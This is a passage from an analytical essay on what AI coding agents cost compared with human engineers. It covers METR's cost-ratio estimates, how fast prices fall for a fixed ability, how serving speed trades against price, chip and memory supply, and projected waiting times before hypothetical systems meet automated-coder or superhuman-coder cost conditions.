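At METR's central estimate, people would have achieved Opus 4.8's whole improvement for about $3,750, so the agent's cost ratio was about 2.7 if it used its full $10,000. The agent gained about 1.3% from its first $3,300 and around 0.2% from the remaining $6,700. People could have achieved that last 0.2% for about $450. A company that wanted the best value would have switched to people as soon as the next dollar bought more improvement from a person, which would have happened even before the agent reached its expenditure horizon.

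Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so tokens would have accounted for $1,000 to $3,000 of a $10,000 budget. On token costs alone, Opus 4.8 was cheaper than people, with a cost ratio of about 0.3 to 0.8. Cunningham recommends counting the experiments too, and a company that has to pay for the GPUs would do the same.

METR didn't treat the two sides equally, however. It left out the contributors' spending on GPUs, which was only about $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records, and the roughly 500 hours that one of them spent thinking about and discussing ideas. Including these would make people more expensive and the agents look better. The agents also started from a record that already included improvements by AI, so some of the gains that suit agents best may already have been made.

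METR thought its agents ran experiments inefficiently because they always had so many GPUs available. But cheaper experiments alone couldn't raise Opus 4.8's horizon above $3,750, the amount people would need to spend to find the same improvements. To exceed that, it would have to find better ones. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he singled out GPT-5.5's new way of loading data as good.

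Newer models may already do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* cites Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 matches earlier performance with 26% fewer computing steps and wastes less effort on dead ends. If an agent became better value than people at every budget, it would have no expenditure horizon, and METR would need another way to compare costs.

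The NanoGPT result supports part of Ord's argument. An agent can be very cheap for work within its abilities but very expensive when a company keeps paying for it to look for further improvements. Rein also told AXRP that he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of extra compute.

### What companies actually spend

Fortune reported that the median OpenAI researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents, which provides another check on the 3% figure. If agents cost 3% as much as engineers for the same work, $600 would buy work worth $20,000, or the daily output of about 20 engineers at $120 an hour. By comparison, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up from AI at about fourfold.

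The difference has several possible explanations, and Fortune's figure is consistent with all of them. Agents may cost much more than 3% on a company's harder tasks, or many of their attempts may fail. Researchers may also use cheap agents for work they would never have paid a person to do.

These sums are already comparable to salaries. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, half of the $300,000 a year that METR considers a reasonable salary for a junior AI researcher. The 90th-percentile figure of $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. Companies pay these amounts in addition to the researchers' salaries.

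### Which cost conditions would today's agents meet?

If today's agents could do all of an engineer's work as cheaply as they do METR's tasks, they would cost 6% as much as the engineer, or $7.20 for each hour of work that an engineer does for $120. This figure allows for failures at a 50% success rate.

They would easily meet the human cost parity rule that Lifland and Jurkovic used for RE-Bench. They would also meet the cost condition in AI Impacts' "better and more cheaply" for engineering, though not for the lowest-paid work.

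Agents could also fit within the automated coder's (AC's) budget. In the invented lab, 5% of the compute costs $50 per hour of an engineer's work. If the lab's engineers are 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors, agents cost between $36 and $130 for the same work, so they may or may not fit within that budget. At OpenBrain, 5% of the compute is worth about $600 per hour of an engineer's work, so they would fit easily. These comparisons use the prices customers pay, and a company running its own model would probably pay less.

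The agents are much further from meeting the conditions for a superhuman coder (SC), which allow less than six cents for an hour of human-equivalent work in the invented lab and about 67 cents at OpenBrain. At $7.20, the agents cost about 130 times the lab's limit and 11 times OpenBrain's. Adjusting for engineers who know the code would widen both gaps.

Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to judge because it requires comparable "all-inclusive costs" for any team. An agent doing well-defined coding would probably pass even if an engineer spent 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of its work. On the NanoGPT speedrun, Opus 4.8 would pass if Google DeepMind counted only the cost of tokens, but would probably fail if it also counted the cost of experiments. Google DeepMind's research teams do both kinds of work, so the result could depend on which team the company chose to test.

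## How fast the price of AI work is falling, and what speed costs

Today's agents would have to become 11 to 130 times cheaper to fit a superhuman coder's (SC's) budget, depending on the company. Published estimates of how fast prices fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

The lowest price at which any model can reach a given test score falls quickly, but the price of using the leading model can rise over the same period. In an example from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), running a model becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, so the best score becomes ten times more expensive.

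The waiting-time formula uses the price of a fixed ability, because it starts from a system that already has the skill.

### The price of a fixed ability

In 2025 Epoch AI compared AI models' prices and scores on six benchmarks of science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation. For each benchmark it set thresholds at the scores of models that had once been the best, such as GPT-4. It then fitted an exponential trend to the prices of the models that reached a threshold more cheaply than all earlier ones.

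For example, in March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 cost $0.12 per million tokens and scored 53%. The price trend through these two models and the four between them is a 40-fold fall per year.

Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and threshold. The median was 50-fold, which Lifland used for the SC forecast. The fastest falls were recent, and the median rose to 200-fold when Epoch AI removed the data from before January 2024. Epoch AI was less sure that the fastest falls would persist.

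The study is weak evidence about the cost of agents. It measures the price per token and excludes reasoning models because they use many more tokens, writing long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the cost of running the whole benchmark and found similar rates. In the trend where the two differed most, the cost fell 200-fold a year and the price per token 400-fold. But those benchmarks consist mostly of short questions. An agent may read the same files dozens of times and start again when its code fails, and a small, cheap model may need more attempts than a large one.

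Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, so their estimates cover reasoning models too. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025.

| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% confidence interval | Prices used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
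| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

The software test is the closest of the three to an engineer's work, and its estimate is the least certain. The estimate's range includes factors below one, which would mean costs rose, so the data can't rule out that software work became no cheaper.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the most recent large estimate, that the price of AI work is falling 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. One version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

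Roodman and Bye also found that the price of an ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older. The cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with costs falling 31-fold a year for the highest science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The slowdown depends on the ability's age rather than the calendar date, so new abilities can keep getting cheaper quickly. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, finds that the overall decline is accelerating, with a given level of ability costing about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

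None of Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks tests software engineering. One reader of their article objected that the price of finished work also includes retries, checking and human approval, and expected that price to fall much more slowly. The objection is strong for agents, because human review can already cost far more than the tokens.

A reasonable central guess is that an agent's running costs fall about tenfold a year. This rate lies between the software and mathematics estimates in the table and is close to Roodman and Bye's average. A 50-fold annual fall is plausible for the first year of a new ability but harder to defend over several years.

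### How much of the fall comes from needing less computing

The price of a task can fall because the task takes less computing, because chips get cheaper, or because companies accept lower profits. Any of these brings an AI closer to cost parity for a customer who pays by the token. But a lab can run more copies on the chips it already owns only if each copy needs less computing.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate this part separately. They look only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to cost. The cost of a given science score fell 4.6-fold a year for these models. Computing itself became about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43:

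4.6 ÷ 1.43 = 3.2

The estimate from the mathematics test is almost the same, at 3.3. So the computing needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of roughly three a year, although the 90% interval for the science estimate runs from 1.5 to 6.8. On the mathematics test, the cost across all models fell about 2.5 times as fast as the cost for open-weight models alone. The difference could come from lower profit margins or from faster technical progress at companies that keep their models private.

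Tadepalli gives the 3.2-fold estimate half the weight in a combined figure for AI efficiency and splits the rest equally among three other estimates. In one, the computing needed to reach a fixed score at image recognition halves every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold gain a year. Another, based on training language models, counts only gains that do not depend on a model's scale, which amount to about 9% a year.

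Waiting times are roughly twice as long with a 3.2-fold annual fall as with a tenfold one. A lab that wants to run its AI coders on a fixed number of chips should therefore expect to wait longer than published token prices suggest.

### The price of the best available ability

The leading models have not followed the same downward path. The table lists the prices of several leading models per million tokens.

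| Model | When it was current | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | $8 | $40 |

The GPT-5.5 price comes from Gizmodo. The Opus prices come from eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), which notes that Anthropic has charged the same for every Opus model since Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the current price of the company's best public model. This price per token is 60% higher than that of its best model a year earlier, but 20% lower than Fable 5.1's.

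Each of these prices buys more than it used to. Opus 5 costs the same as Opus 4.5, and Anthropic says it "comes close to the frontier intelligence of Claude Fable 5". Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE, a software engineering test, while the more expensive Fable 5.1 scored 56.3%.

Prices for a whole class of models fall slowly because companies keep replacing the models in it with better ones. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is a fall of only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year.

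The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If an agent reads nine tokens for every one it writes, the average price per million tokens is $7 for Opus 4.5 and $11.20 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 would be cheaper for the same task if it used at least 38% fewer tokens. When Fable 5.2 rereads text it has recently processed, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the usual input price. Agents reread a great deal, so cost estimates based on list prices can be far too high.

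Heavier usage has pushed costs up. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that an agent may go back and forth with its tools 20 to 100 times in a single task. Running the firm's full set of tests on Opus 4.8 cost more than $4,000. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year up to November 2025.

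Higher spending explains much more of the progress on some benchmarks than on others. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, progress on the science test was about half as fast. On the software and mathematics tests, the leading models improved 12% and 14% faster than models at constant cost. These small differences fit Redwood Research's finding that limits on spending barely slowed the growth of time horizons.

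An ability that only the newest model has could still be very expensive at first. If a definition has a cost condition, the price of the best model determines how far the ability initially is from meeting that condition, and the rate at which the price of a fixed ability falls determines how fast that gap closes.

### Why faster tokens cost more

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The chips can use each reading for many users at once, so a company that serves users in large batches spreads the cost of the reading among them.

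Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, considers a provider running Meta's Llama 3 70B on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Each user gets 70 tokens a second, and the machine uses 15% of its processing power. That works out to about 8,500 tokens a second across about 120 users, based on the H100's specifications. At $2 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost about $0.52.

If the same machine served only one user, that user would get at most 2.7 times the speed, because the eight chips together can read the model's 140 gigabytes of weights no more than about 190 times a second. A million tokens would then cost about $23, or 44 times as much.

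Batches between these extremes offer better value. Each extra user adds some arithmetic and more text for the chips to read from memory, so everyone's tokens arrive a little later. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut costs by a factor of 2.6. If the machine was fully occupied in both cases, it produced 2.6 times as many tokens for six times as many requests, so each request ran at about 43% of its earlier speed. Returning to 8 requests would make each one 2.3 times as fast, at 2.6 times the price.

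A provider can also divide the weights among more chips, so that each has less to read. The chips then have to exchange results many times for every token, and these exchanges take time however many chips there are, so beyond some speed extra chips hardly help. Erdil's model accounts for arithmetic, memory, network capacity and network delays, and searches for the fastest arrangement at each cost per token.

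Specialized chips can raise that limit. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, with on-chip memory thousands of times faster than an H100's. But each processor holds only 44 gigabytes, so even Llama 3 70B needs four, and the leading models are probably much larger.

### Can a company buy 30-fold speed?

Anthropic sells a fast mode that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast. When it launched in February 2026, it cost six times the normal price (Willison, 2026, *7th February 2026*). Anthropic has since cut that to twice the normal price.

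| Model | Normal price (input/output) | Fast price (input/output) | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5/$25 | $30/$150 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5/$25 | $10/$50 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | $16/$80 | 2 |

Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic charged half its normal price for Fable 5.1 when a customer submitted work in batches for later processing.

A superhuman coder (SC) must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second. Epoch AI assumes people think at 380 words a minute, which is about 8 tokens a second. By this measure, Opus 5 is about 6 times as fast as a person, or about 16 times as fast in fast mode. It would need to write 250 tokens a second to be 30 times as fast.

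An agent's work speeds up less than its token generation does. If an agent spends a third of its time running code and tests, fast mode shortens only the other two-thirds. Generating tokens 2.5 times as fast then lets the agent finish only 1.7 times as fast, while every token still costs twice as much.

Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that agents work at about five times human speed on METR's tasks. Paying for Anthropic's fast mode could raise that to at most 12.5 times, still short of the 30 times required for an SC. To close the gap, a company would need a further 2.4-fold speedup, perhaps by using agents that need fewer tokens or by dividing each task among several agents.

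As a rough extrapolation, if every further 2.5-fold gain in speed doubled the price per token, the sixfold gain that today's agents need would make tokens about four times as expensive, and a 30-fold gain would make them 13 times as expensive. Dean's calculation for the chips expected in 2027 implies a similar price increase, with each token taking about 15 times as much computing at 30 times the speed. The actual increase could be much higher, since the physical limits get harder to overcome at higher speeds.

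Extra speed can be worth a higher price. An agent in fast mode produces 2.5 times as many tokens an hour at twice the price per token, so it costs as much to run as five ordinary agents. Under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, a worker who is 2.5 times as fast is worth 2.5², or 6.25, ordinary workers, so the extra speed is worth buying. At February's price, which was six times the ordinary rate, the fast agent cost as much as 15 ordinary ones, more than it was worth.

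By this rule, fast mode is worth buying when it increases speed by a larger factor than price. It is not worth buying for the agent that spends a third of its time running code, which would finish 1.7 times as fast at twice the price. Anthropic recommends normal speed for long autonomous tasks and fast mode for work where a person is waiting for the answer.

### More chips, and a shortage of memory

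The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's November 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from newer chips that suit this work better. A chip's performance at running models can improve much more than its raw computing speed, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*.

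Memory limits how fast this can continue. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, treat the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as the bottleneck in chip production. From projected shipments for 2025 to 2027, they estimate that the resulting chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. Running nonstop, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

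It is unclear whether all these chips will make AI work cheaper. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, and predicted that the price of the best models would rise as a result. But Li and Bye's figures suggest that prices could fall instead. If a fifth of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, while recent growth would take the leading developers' revenue to only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell that much computing, developers would need demand to grow even faster or would have to lower prices.

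The price of chips affects when an AI reaches cost parity, but not whether it fits within a given share of a lab's compute. Suppose a shortage raises the cost of a GPU-hour in the invented lab from $2 to $3. An hour of System B's work then costs $3,000, six times as much as an engineer's. If that cost falls tenfold each year, B reaches parity after nine months instead of seven. The shortage doesn't move B further from fitting within 5% of the lab's compute, because each copy still needs 1,000 GPUs.

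Buying more chips, by contrast, brings B closer to fitting within the 5% but doesn't bring its cost any closer to an engineer's wage. Growth in the industry's compute helps B reach cost parity only if it makes GPU-hours cheaper.

More chips may also help less than they seem to, because an SC must supply 30 agents for every engineer. Tadepalli cites data showing that staff numbers at AI labs have grown by about 140% a year (2.4-fold) since the launch of ChatGPT. If a lab's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold and its staff 2.4-fold, its capacity per engineer would grow only 1.9-fold. Read literally, the definition of the automated coder (AC) fixes the budget at 5% of the compute a company has today, so more chips would not help it at all.

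### Waiting times for the two invented systems

The table applies these rates to Systems A and B, assuming they already have the necessary skill. The first two rates are steady falls of 10-fold and 50-fold a year. The third follows Roodman and Bye's pattern. It starts at 75-fold a year, slows steadily over two years to 4.7-fold a year, and stays there. The last is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the fall in computing alone.

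| Condition | Fall needed | 10-fold a year | 50-fold a year | Slowing from 75-fold | 3.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B reaches cost parity | 4-fold | 0.6 years | 0.35 years | 0.3 years | 1.2 years |
| B becomes an AC | 9-fold | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.6 years | 1.9 years |
| A becomes an SC | 360-fold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 5.1 years |
| B becomes an SC | 36,000-fold | 4.6 years | 2.7 years | 5.0 years | 9.0 years |

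B reaches cost parity and becomes an AC within two years at every rate of price decline, so even an expensive first system would not delay those milestones for long. The SC dates are much less certain. If the decline slows over time, B becomes an AC as early as it does when prices fall 50-fold a year, but takes longer to become an SC than it would at a steady tenfold a year, because most of the wait comes after the fast early declines.

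All the figures for the AC and SC assume that costs fall because each copy needs less computing. If most of the fall in token prices came from lower profits, the waits would be closer to those in the last column. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competition and better technology bring the price down. A lab that runs its own model never pays that premium, so its costs might not fall at the 75-fold rate.

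The table also holds the lab's staff and chips constant. If the lab's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold a year while the computing needed per copy fell 3.2-fold a year, A would become an SC after 2.2 years instead of 5.1. If staff also grew 2.4-fold a year, it would take 3.2 years.

The SC figures also assume that cost rises only in proportion to speed. If the lab also paid the 13-fold premium suggested by fast mode, both SC dates would be 1.1 years later at the tenfold rate and eight months later at the 50-fold rate. The premium would not affect cost parity or the AC, because neither has a separate speed condition.

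Suppose today's agents could already do all of an engineer's work. On the same assumptions, if prices fell tenfold a year, the agents would fit an SC's budget after about one year at OpenBrain and about two years in the invented lab. If prices fell 3.2-fold a year, it would take about two years at OpenBrain and four in the invented lab.
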